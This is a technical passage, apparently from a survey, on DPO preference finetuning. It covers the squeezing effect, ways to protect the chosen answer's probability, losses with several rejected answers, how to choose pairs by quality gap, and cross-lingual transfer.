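Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, described a different mechanism, which they called the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of a token that is already unlikely, most other tokens lose probability too, and the most likely token gains it.

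The reason is how a model turns scores into probabilities. Lowering one token's log-probability by gradient descent reduces that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. The table shows one such update, with a step size of 1, on a choice between four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
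| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D could take only 0.010 from D's own probability, yet B's fell by 0.061 and C's by 0.034, and all of it went to A. Pushing down A, the most likely token, instead spreads probability among the alternatives. Off-policy rejected answers often contain tokens like D, which the model was unlikely to write anyway, while answers sampled from the model contain more tokens like A. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason on-policy DPO tends to work better.

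The table leaves out the upward push on the chosen answer. When the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, this push cancels the changes to all other tokens' scores, so there is no squeeze. The one-token experiments with "No" and "Never" therefore need the explanation from hidden states. In longer answers, the two texts soon diverge, and the rejected answer's tokens then follow text that the chosen answer doesn't contain, so nothing cancels the squeeze there. Because the same weights process all text, the change can spread to other answers, including the chosen one.

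Ren and Sutherland checked the prediction on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. All of these fell during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probabilities of the most likely next token at each position of the chosen answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than the log-probability of the chosen answers had risen during SFT.

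A model that puts more and more probability on the tokens it already favours may start to repeat itself, and it also reinforces its existing biases. Most DPO runs use far fewer than eight passes, so the effect is probably smaller in normal training.

Later work found the same pattern. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that standard DPO on Pythia-410M lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 11.90 and of rejected answers by 26.35, and raised that of the most likely output by 5.85. With β = 0.1, the difference between the two drops would give a margin of about 1.4, which looks healthy even though the chosen answers had become about 150,000 times less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy" negatives, which the model already ranks low. DPO reduces the weight of such pairs, but often not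 by enough.

On-policy data only partly prevents displacement. The two chat models in the refusal experiment were trained on their own answers, and displacement still occurred. Sampling both answers from one model avoids very unlikely rejected answers, but the two answers in each pair tend to be similar.

### The effect over a whole training run

The squeezing effect describes a single update, but a training run has hundreds or thousands. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* whether pushing down the probability of rejected answers determines a model's final state.

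They had the fully trained model answer a set of held-out prompts, then calculated two gradients at each of several checkpoints saved earlier in training. One gradient was for the part of the DPO loss that makes the chosen answer more likely, and the other was for the part that makes the rejected answer less likely. The inner product of each with the gradient of the loss on the final model's answers shows whether that part was moving the model towards those answers or away from them. Tracking probabilities alone can't separate the effects of the two parts, because both act at once.

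The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback. On prompts similar to the training data, the chosen answers moved the model towards its final behaviour, and the rejected answers had no clear effect of this kind. On helpfulness prompts from another dataset, the chosen answers again moved the model towards its final behaviour at first, while the rejected answers moved it away. These roles reversed later in training. In Qwen3-1.7B, too, the rejected answers made a sustained contribution only later in training.

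This limits what one can conclude from the squeezing effect. A single update against an answer does move probability to the most likely tokens, and such updates steered the model steadily when Wang and colleagues trained only on undesirable answers. In DPO, the chosen answers partly counteract these updates, and early in training the rejected answers act more like a brake. The researchers suggest that the rejected answers' later influence on unfamiliar prompts may help DPO generalise better than SFT. This could matter for languages missing from the preference data, but both prompt sets were in English.

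Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that training on wrong answers helped a model identify plausible mistakes, while training on correct answers alone hardly reduced their likelihood. Near misses had the most influence. The warning against similar pairs doesn't seem to apply here because the model used likelihood ratios on multiple-choice questions. It didn't have to write an answer, so it could benefit from near misses without the risk that probability would move to some third answer.

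### Ways to protect the chosen answer

The most direct remedy is to penalise a fall in the chosen answer's probability. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, replaces the margin in the DPO loss with

margin − β × λ × max(0, log [π_ref(y_c | x) / π(y_c | x)])

The extra term is zero as long as the chosen answer is at least as likely as under the reference model. Below that level, the penalty grows with the size of the fall, at a rate set by λ. With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, the case from the start of the section with log-ratios of +2 and −3 still gives 0.5. The case with −4 and −9 now gives 0.5 − 0.1 × 5 × 4 = −1.5, and its loss rises from 0.474 to 1.701. The upward push on the chosen answer is here six times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one.

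A simpler option is to add an imitation term, as in SFT:

DPO loss − λ × log π(y_c | x)

This term always pushes up the probability of the chosen answer, even when that probability has not fallen. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, DPO pushes each answer with a strength of 0.05 at a margin of 0, and the extra term doubles the push on the chosen one. At a margin of 2, the DPO push falls to 0.012, but the total push on the chosen answer is still 0.062. Late in training, the method therefore mostly imitates the chosen answers, which is useful only if those answers are good.

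Liu and colleagues describe a similar term in SLiC-HF, a method developed at about the same time as DPO. The term trains the model to imitate either a supervised example or the best of several answers from the SFT model. The rest of the loss pushes the preferred and rejected answers apart only until their log-probabilities differ by a set amount.

In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues compared adding a likelihood term with filtering the training pairs. The added term prevented the fall in refusals, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Training on a separate set of "gold" answers, which came from various models and had human labels, also caused no displacement.

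Discarding at least 85% of the pairs is a serious drawback where preference data is scarce. In this experiment, the filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, so a team that has already labelled its responses for refusal might get much of the benefit by dropping those pairs directly. It could also generate more answers until each pair contains one refusal and one non-refusal. Calculating the CHES scores takes comparatively little compute, because it requires only one pass of the model over the data and no training.

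Other remedies try to reduce the squeeze. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so DPO no longer pushes down tokens the model would hardly ever write. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with one that had imitated chosen answers alone, with ChatGPT as judge. After four passes of DPO it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as judge. After six passes the figures were 67% and 54%. *Gradient-Gated DPO* instead weakens the push on a rejected answer once it has become very unlikely. Wang and colleagues vary the strength of the downward push during training. They report better results than the corresponding baselines in preference alignment, reasoning and tool use.

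### When a falling probability does no harm

DPO has improved many models despite displacement, so a fall in the chosen answer's probability can't always be harmful. Razin and colleagues call the fall benign when the answers that become more likely are as good as the chosen one. For example, a request for a birthday poem has many good answers, so the user is no worse off if the chosen poem becomes 55 times less likely and other good poems take its place.

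Some decline in the probability of the chosen answers is expected. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument for this by Rafailov and other researchers. If the reference model learned to imitate the chosen answers during SFT, those answers are roughly a sample of what it writes. Averaged over such a sample, the log-ratio log [π / π_ref] equals minus a KL divergence, so the average can't be positive. It is zero before DPO training starts, and any change to the policy therefore lowers it.

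The earlier example with three answers shows this for the best policy at β = 1. Its implicit rewards, weighted by the reference probabilities, average 0.5 × 0.45 − 0.3 × 0.55 − 0.2 × 1.55 = −0.25. Answers from the reference model have become less likely on average, even though the policy has improved as much as the objective allows.

The argument depends on the chosen answers being typical of the reference model. It applies less if they are much better than the model's usual output, or if another model wrote them and SFT didn't include them. It also doesn't show where the lost probability goes. A large fall in probability is more worrying when only a narrow range of answers is acceptable, as with refusals, factual questions or the steps of a calculation. Even then, the new answers might be correct but worded differently.

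When displacement occurs, the average implicit reward of the chosen answers turns negative. This is a reason to sample answers and read them, but not necessarily to stop training. For a multilingual model, the sample should include prompts in every language that matters, since some of the lost probability could go to answers in the wrong language.

### Using several rejected answers

If one rejected answer doesn't specify where the probability should go, several might rule out more of the bad alternatives. Two common extensions of the loss use several rejected answers. In the formulas below, r_c is the implicit reward of the chosen answer and r₁ to r_k are those of the k rejected answers.

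Direct Multi-Preference Optimization (DMPO) compares the chosen answer with the average of the rejected ones:

−log σ(r_c − (r₁ + … + r_k) / k)

Softmax-DPO (S-DPO) uses the Plackett-Luce model to ask how likely the chosen answer is to beat all the others:

−log [exp(r_c) / (exp(r_c) + exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_k))]

With a single rejected answer, DMPO and S-DPO both reduce to ordinary DPO. With more, they can behave very differently. Suppose the chosen answer has an implicit reward of 0 and three rejected answers have −4, −4 and +1, so the policy wrongly ranks the last one above the chosen answer. DMPO averages the rejected rewards to −2.33, which gives a loss of only 0.09. The S-DPO loss is 1.32, and 99% of its downward push goes to the wrongly ranked answer.

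Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicPO*, measured what this does in a recommendation system. Their model, based on Llama-2-7B, used a person's listening history from the music service LastFM to pick the next item from 21 candidates. The table gives the share of correct picks. MPPO is another method that uses several rejected answers, and a dash marks an unreported figure.

| Rejected items in training | DMPO | MPPO | S-DPO |
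|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6218 | – | 0.6389 |
| 3 | 0.6332 | – | – |
| 5 | – | 0.6922 (best) | – |
| 15 | 0.5847 | – | – |
| 19 | 0.5936 | 0.6649 | 0.6754 |

DMPO did best with three rejected items and was worse with 15 than with one, even though its training loss kept falling. S-DPO improved steadily up to 19 rejected items. Hu and colleagues attribute DMPO's decline to averaging over the rejected items, because the many easy ones outweigh the few that are hard to tell from the right answer. During DMPO training, the share of rejected items that were about as likely as the right one, or more likely, under the model rose from 6.3% to 7.6%.

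The paper's own method, DynamicPO, trains only on the hard rejected items. It uses every rejected item to which the model currently assigns a higher probability than the chosen one. If there are none, it sorts the rejected items into three clusters by log-probability and uses the top cluster. It also adjusts β for each item. In the main experiments, it selected an average of 3.4 of 15 items. With 19 items available, it raised DMPO to 0.6854 and MPPO to 0.7010, so a large pool does no harm if training concentrates on the hard items.

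The small differences in the table are weak evidence. The dataset has 1,220 listening histories, and a tenth of them, about 122, are for testing. DMPO's gain from using three rejected items instead of one amounts to between one and two test histories. The later drop amounts to about six, which is more convincing but still a small number.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, also found that three negatives worked best, in their case for models that answer questions about images. Using five instead lowered the score on HallusionBench, a test for invented details. Three carefully selected negatives improved the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model by an average of 5.35% over its starting point, while three random ones made it 0.36% worse. Ordinary DPO without negative images improved it by 3.85%.

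### Borrowing rejected answers within a batch

Training on more rejected answers normally takes more computation. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, avoid this by sharing rejected items between users in the same batch. Their program reuses the log-probability it has already calculated for a rejected item given another user's history. This is an approximation, because an item's probability depends on the history, so they share items only between users with similar tastes, as measured by a small separate recommendation model.

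Adding this to S-DPO raised its accuracy from 0.6661 to 0.7408 on book recommendations and from 0.6448 to 0.6857 on LastFM. Using 33 rejected items, three from the user and three from each of ten similar users, brought no further improvement over using fewer.

Liu and colleagues describe RPO, which compares chosen and rejected answers across prompts in a batch and weights each comparison by how similar the prompts are. In chat data, most answers borrowed from other prompts would be irrelevant to the new one, but RPO might yield useful comparisons if a batch contained, say, ten requests for help with a job application.

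### How much of this applies to chat models

The recommendation tests don't justify using the number three in a chat project. In those tests, every answer was a short title from a fixed list, exactly one was correct, and unchosen items took no effort to collect. A chat answer can be hundreds of tokens long and has many acceptable alternatives, and someone has to generate and judge each rejected one. The evidence from image models is even less direct, because the negatives were wrong images and the loss compared the probability of the same text given the right image and given the wrong ones. Hu and colleagues leave dialogue to future work.

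The weakness of averaging is more likely to carry over to chat data, because it follows from the formula. A chat prompt can easily have two clearly bad rejected answers and one that is plausible but wrong, and DMPO would give that set a low loss. S-DPO, or a separate DPO pair for each rejected answer, would keep training against the plausible one.

The budget for extra rejected answers could also go toward more prompts. Judging one chosen and three rejected answers for each of 1,000 prompts means judging 4,000 answers, enough for ordinary pairs on 2,000 prompts. Neither the recommendation experiments nor the image experiments compared these options. For a language with little preference data, the additional prompts would at least cover more of what people ask.

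## How far apart the two responses should be

A team with several answers to a prompt must choose which two to pair. A common rule is to pair the best with the worst, which maximises the difference in quality. Experiments from 2025 give reasons to doubt this rule, but their results support different alternatives.

### What the quality gap measures

The quality gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The scores usually come from a reward model or an LLM judge. The gap stays the same throughout offline training, whereas the margin changes because it is calculated from the policy's own probabilities. If a judge gives two answers 4.8 and 4.3 out of 5, the gap is 0.5. Answers that score 2.0 and 1.5 have the same gap, even though the chosen answer is poor.

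The quality gap between two responses is also different from how similar their wording is. A correct calculation and a copy with one wrong digit are nearly identical but can differ greatly in quality, while two equally good replies to a request for dinner ideas may share few words. Similar texts can cause harm in DPO, but this doesn't prove that small quality gaps do.

These properties tend to change together. A team that samples 50 answers instead of five, then pairs the best with the worst, gets a better chosen answer, a worse rejected answer and a wider gap between them. If the model improves, any of these could be the reason.

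### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it already writes. Their simplest test measured quality by the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training.

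| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in the examples. DPO went far past that number, because the pairs favoured more headings but set no upper limit. By the end, nearly every word was a heading. The result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can exaggerate any difference between the two answers, whether or not it is useful.

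The same team then tested general ability with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had not yet had preference training. For each of about 271,000 prompts, they took the chosen answer from a small model and the rejected answer from an even smaller one in the same family. No judge compared the answers. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Average score |
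|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The original pairs came from much larger models, and labelling them with OpenAI's GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Qwen2.5 3B scores 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the model it helped to train. Qwen2.5 1.5B scores 45.8, yet using its answers as the chosen responses still brought a gain of 2.1 points. Model size was a noisy guide to quality, but GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs.

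Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classification model, in which each classifier is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on how closely it aligns with the correct direction. Suppose this alignment is 0.8 for the student, 0.3 for the teacher that supplies chosen labels and 0.1 for the teacher that supplies rejected ones. Copying either teacher would make the student worse, but subtracting the weaker teacher's direction from the stronger one's leaves a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the correct direction. The rest of the difference is error, which rarely lines up with the student's errors when there are many dimensions.

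For a student with an alignment of 0.8, the useful part of the update is proportional to 0.2 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.072. At an alignment of 0.95 it falls to 0.020, so a stronger student gains less from the same two teachers. The proof covers only this simple classifier and requires training to stop before the teachers' errors build up.

The researchers tested how large the gap should be by making 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark results improved as the gap in average score grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen answers also helped, but only slightly once they matched the level of the model being trained.

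Training on two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training. The researchers suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because DPO then makes good behaviour less likely.

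### When the chosen answer matters more

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same Tülu model and concluded that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They used a reward model to sort five answers to each prompt into quality levels, then varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers one at a time. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after training on UltraFeedback prompts. The starting model scored 12.7%.

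| Level of the answer that varies | Rejected answer varies, chosen is the best | Chosen answer varies, rejected is the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Best | – | 36.5 |
| High | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Medium | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| Low | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| Worst | 36.5 | – |

Making the rejected answer worse added at most 2.9 points, while making the chosen answer better added up to 10.7. Both changes also widen the reward gap between the two answers, so the team ran a further test with identical chosen answers and different rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 reward points raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised it by 0.8. When they instead improved both answers and kept the gap roughly constant, the win rate rose by 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons. Each reward point of improvement in the chosen answers raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points, compared with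 0.3 to 0.9 for each reward point added to the gap.

Another of their results helps explain the difference from the delta learning experiments. SFT on the best answers alone reached a win rate of 35.8%, almost as high as the 36.5% for DPO with the best and worst answers, so the model could get most of the benefit by imitating the best answers. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from weaker models, SFT lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5. The chosen answers contained nothing worth imitating, so the model could learn only from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

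Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, π_c and π_r:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × [π_c(y | x) / π_r(y | x)]^(1/β)

They infer that the chosen answers limit how good the policy can become. With a small β, however, the formula allows the policy to become much better than the chosen answers. Suppose the reference model gives good answers half the time, and good answers make up 60% of the chosen ones and 40% of the rejected ones. The ratio in brackets is then 1.5 for good answers and 0.67 for bad ones, a factor of 2.25 in favour of good answers. With β = 1, the best policy gives good answers 69% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor becomes 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300, and the share of good answers exceeds 99.9%. Real runs usually stop long before this point, but the direction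 agrees with the delta learning results.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) adds a theoretical argument for including good answers. In the paper's analysis, training does not push an answer up or down if it never appears in the data. In a neural network, however, answers share weights, and in the researchers' experiment one update on a single pair also raised the probability of an answer similar to the chosen one. The headings experiment is a more extreme case, because no training answer had anywhere near 81 headings.

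The source of a rejected answer may matter more than how bad it is. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of data with rejected answers generated by the model itself, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality chosen answers, and from 25.8% to 27.7% with low-quality ones. The first gain is larger than any they got by making the rejected answers worse.

### Picking the rejected answer from many samples

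When one model writes all the answers, sampling more of them doesn't necessarily produce better pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and calculated the mean score μ and standard deviation σ for each prompt. They kept the answers with the highest and lowest scores and those nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They then trained four Llama and Mistral models on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven positions.

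The best results generally came from a chosen answer at or near the top and a rejected answer near μ − 2σ. Suppose a model writes 20 answers to a question, with these invented scores:

| Score | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |

The mean μ is 140 / 20 = 7. The squared distances from the mean add up to 80, so the standard deviation σ is √(80 / 20) = 2 and μ − 2σ = 3. The max-min rule pairs an answer that scored 9 with the one that scored 1, which might be a single phrase repeated to the end. The rule from Xiao and colleagues pairs the same 9 with the answer that scored 3, perhaps a fluent reply that misreads the question.

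They repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 23.8%. In the results below, the chosen answer is always the highest-scoring one.

| Position of rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 |
| μ | 48.2 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 |

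The difference between μ − 2σ and μ is 0.9 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.24 across repeated AlpacaEval runs in the Olmo 3 project. The results are good evidence against both extremes, but they don't show that choosing a rejected answer at μ − 2σ works better than choosing an average one.

They also don't rule out max-min pairing with a small number of samples. Its win rate was 45.2% with five samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the lowest score would average 1.2σ below the mean with five samples, 1.9σ with 20, 2.3σ with 60 and 3.0σ with 400. The win rate therefore starts to fall at about the point where the rejected answer becomes a rare failure.

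For teams that can't generate hundreds of samples, the researchers suggest using the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected response. They treat this as a substitute for μ − 2σ, although under a normal distribution it would be closer to μ − σ. It probably works because the rejected response's exact score makes little difference in this range.

The researchers attribute the failure of max-min pairs to overfitting, since those runs had the lowest training loss but did not produce the best answers. Their mathematical argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, but that loss contains only implicit rewards, so the argument supports this explanation indirectly at best. A simpler possibility is that the model quickly learns to tell a good answer from a broken one, so the pair's weight in the gradient shrinks before the model has learned much about its more common mistakes.

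### The best and worst of 24 models

The offline dataset for Apertus 1.5 applies max-min pairing to answers from a much wider range of models, 24 in all, with between 0.5 billion and 675 billion parameters. An LLM judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Instead of taking the judge's most likely rating, Xu and colleagues averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. For example, a 70% probability of a 5 and a 30% probability of a 4 gave a rating of 4.7. They then used the average of the four ratings to pick the best and worst answers.

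The resulting pairs have a mean gap of 3.77 out of a possible 4, so on the 1-to-5 scale the chosen answers must average at least 4.77 and the rejected ones at most 1.23. Of the rejected answers, 96.7% score below 2. A single model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 37.5% of the rejected answers, about nine times its share if every model had contributed equally.

Xu and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which max-min was the best of several pairing rules, and they consider this consistent with the delta learning hypothesis. But the delta learning gains levelled off at a gap of about 0.55, also on a five-point scale, though with a different judge. Those results suggest that a gap of 3.77 is unnecessary, but they don't show that it is harmful. The warning from Xiao and colleagues doesn't apply directly either, because they paired a model's best answers with its own rare failures, whereas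 many of the rejected Apertus answers are probably typical of a much weaker model.

These easy negatives can teach a model to avoid serious faults, such as ignoring the question or making up facts. The chosen answers, nearly all excellent by the judge's standards, also give it something to imitate. But these pairs can hardly teach it to choose between a very good answer and one with a small mistake, because they almost never include that choice. A fine-tuned model with 8 or 70 billion parameters may also rarely make the mistakes of a model with 1.7 billion. If one model wrote so many of the rejected answers, the policy can also lower its loss by learning to avoid that model's style.

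This may be one reason why offline DPO left the smaller Apertus model's IFEval score unchanged, while online DPO raised it by almost six points. An answer can be good in most respects and still break an instruction about format or length. Online DPO also uses max-min pairs, but in this comparison it chose from only eight answers, all generated by the current policy. Under a normal distribution, the worst of eight would be only 1.4σ below the mean, and it would contain mistakes the policy still makes. The two methods also used different losses and judges, so the gap between chosen and rejected answers can't explain the result by itself. A clean test would keep the offline chosen answers and replace the rejected ones with answers that score, say, 3 or 4.

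### Changing only the flaw

Another way to make pairs is to correct just the flawed parts of an answer, so that the two texts differ only where one is better. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) called their version CLAIR. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo revised each answer with as few changes as possible. The revision became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one.

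The revisions changed much more than was needed to correct the errors. In one example, the model stated that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris. The revision corrected this to three, but it also rephrased other sentences and added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. On average, turning an original answer into its revision took 1,108 single-character edits, compared with 1,258 between two separate answers by the same model.

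The researchers tested the pairs with DPO and with a loss of their own, APO-zero:

−σ(r_c) + σ(r_r)

Here r_c and r_r are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. Unlike the DPO loss, the APO-zero loss approaches its minimum only if the trained model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the reference model does. The table shows the change in score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

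| Pairs | Loss | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over the original | DPO | +0.55 | +5.05 |
| | APO-zero | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Two answers by the model, ranked by a judge | DPO | +4.00 | +5.20 |
| | APO-zero | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the model's | DPO | −5.00 | −3.10 |
| | APO-zero | −1.70 | −4.85 |

Revisions produced the best result on both versions, but only with APO-zero, and their lead on the August version was 0.6 points. With ordinary DPO, they did no better than judged pairs of the model's own answers. Each figure is also the best of 18 checkpoints, selected on the test itself, which makes small differences even less reliable. The case for edited pairs in DPO is therefore weak. Geng and colleagues suggest light human edits of weak answers as a cheap source of pairs, but leave this to future work.

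### Differences that have nothing to do with quality

The last two rows of that table don't fit any simple rule about quality. GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so its answers should have given both a high chosen quality and a clear gap. SFT on them improved the model by 2.45 points on the June version, but DPO with the same answers made it worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences between the two texts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen answer and another model wrote every rejected one, so DPO could lower its loss by exaggerating traits of GPT-4 Turbo's writing. Training for 18 passes probably made the problem worse.

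In the successful delta learning pairs, one model also wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. But both models came from the same family and probably wrote in a similar style, so quality would make up more of the difference between their answers. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it doesn't explain why choosing Qwen2.5 72B's answers over 32B's failed, since those models also share a family.

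Part of the disagreement over chosen quality may come from the choice of test. The Tülu model scored 36.1% on AlpacaEval after training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, almost the same as the 36.5% that Pan and colleagues reached with their best chosen answers. The delta learning run used over six times as many prompts, so the comparison is rough. Qwen2.5 3B's answers were average across the 11 benchmarks but better than the Tülu model's in chat, with 17.8% on AlpacaEval compared with 12.2% in the same tests.

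It is probably better to discard only pairs whose chosen answer is far below the model's level. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) used a stricter filter, discarding any pair whose chosen answer scored lower than a new answer from the model in training. They argued that making one good answer less likely does little harm, because many others remain, whereas making a bad answer more likely takes probability away from all the good ones. The filter improved DPO in their experiments, which used Pythia models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, but it now looks too strict because it would remove many of the pairs that later improved the Tülu model.

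A team whose model already writes reasonable answers could sample five to 20 per prompt and pair the best with one of the weaker ones. If much better answers from another model are available, it is safer to use them for SFT first than to pair them with the model's own answers for DPO. These suggestions rest almost entirely on English data, although Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, have since tested the μ − 2σ rule in other languages. If a reward model handles a language poorly, it may give its lowest score to a good answer, and a small gap between scores may be just noise.

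## Whether preference training in one language helps others

Most preference pairs are in English, so speakers of other languages benefit from them only if the effects of training carry over. Cross-lingual transfer occurs when training in one language changes how a model performs in another. The transfer is positive if a model trained on English pairs also gives better answers in Turkish, and negative if its Turkish gets worse, which is also called interference.

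A team with only English preference pairs needs to know whether training on them helps other languages at all. A team that can collect pairs in a few languages needs to know whether the languages it leaves out also benefit. A team whose model already works well in English needs to know whether training in other languages will make its English worse. A good result on one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

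### One language, five languages or 23

Dang and colleagues studied all three questions in 2024. They started from Aya 23 8B, which had been through SFT in 23 languages but had no preference training, and compared four sets of pairs:

- 50,000 pairs in English
- 50,000 pairs in five languages, with 10,000 each in English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese
- 50,000 pairs in 23 languages, with about 2,200 in each
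- 230,000 pairs in 23 languages, with 10,000 in each

For each set, they trained one model with offline DPO and another with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each sampled answer with others to the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Aya model on 200 prompts per language. The table gives the win rate minus the loss rate, so 0 means no improvement.

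| Training data | Method | English | All 23 languages | Languages left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 | DPO | 18.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| | RLOO | 9.0 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Five languages, 50,000 | DPO | 22.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| | RLOO | 25.0 | 18.6 | 19.4 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | DPO | 8.0 | 9.9 | – |
| | RLOO | 16.0 | 16.0 | – |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | DPO | 26.5 | 11.2 | – |
| | RLOO | 18.0 | 16.4 | – |

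English-only DPO clearly improved English, but the gain in the other 22 languages was only 2.0 points, and the true effect could be zero. With 4,400 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because every language used translations of the same prompts. Dang and colleagues describe their results as strong evidence of transfer, which overstates the DPO result. RLOO's gain of 7.3 points is much harder to attribute to chance.

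Training on five languages helped the remaining 18 more than English-only training had helped the other 22. The averages in the table imply that DPO gained roughly 4 points in German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese, about the same as in the languages with no preference pairs. Spreading the 50,000 pairs over all 23 languages raised DPO's average gain from 4.7 to 9.9 points.

The evidence of interference is weaker. With the budget fixed at 50,000 pairs, DPO's English win rate fell from 52.0% to 44.5% when the pairs covered 23 languages instead of one. Dang and colleagues took this as a sign that DPO is prone to interference, but the number of English pairs had also fallen from 50,000 to about 2,200. The two runs with 10,000 English pairs each are a fairer comparison. English gained 22.0 points when the other pairs covered four languages and 26.5 when they covered 22. The second run also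 made over four times as many updates, so the extra languages may not explain the larger gain, but there is no sign that they harmed English.

RLOO may have done better than DPO partly because it learned from Aya's own current answers, whereas the DPO pairs came from two other models. It may also have helped that RLOO used a β of 0.01 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.5 and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, which left its policy freer to move away from the reference model. This freedom also made the largest RLOO run deteriorate badly after half a pass through the data.

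Unlike the English pairs, each non-English pair included a machine translation from English, which the reward model ranked below the other answer 91% of the time. The model being trained could therefore lower its DPO loss by learning to avoid the style of translated text. Some of the benefit of adding languages may come from learning to do this, which isn't possible with English pairs alone.

Later results for offline DPO also show modest transfer. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, found gains of only 0.2 to 0.5 points on benchmarks in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, three languages they had left out of training.

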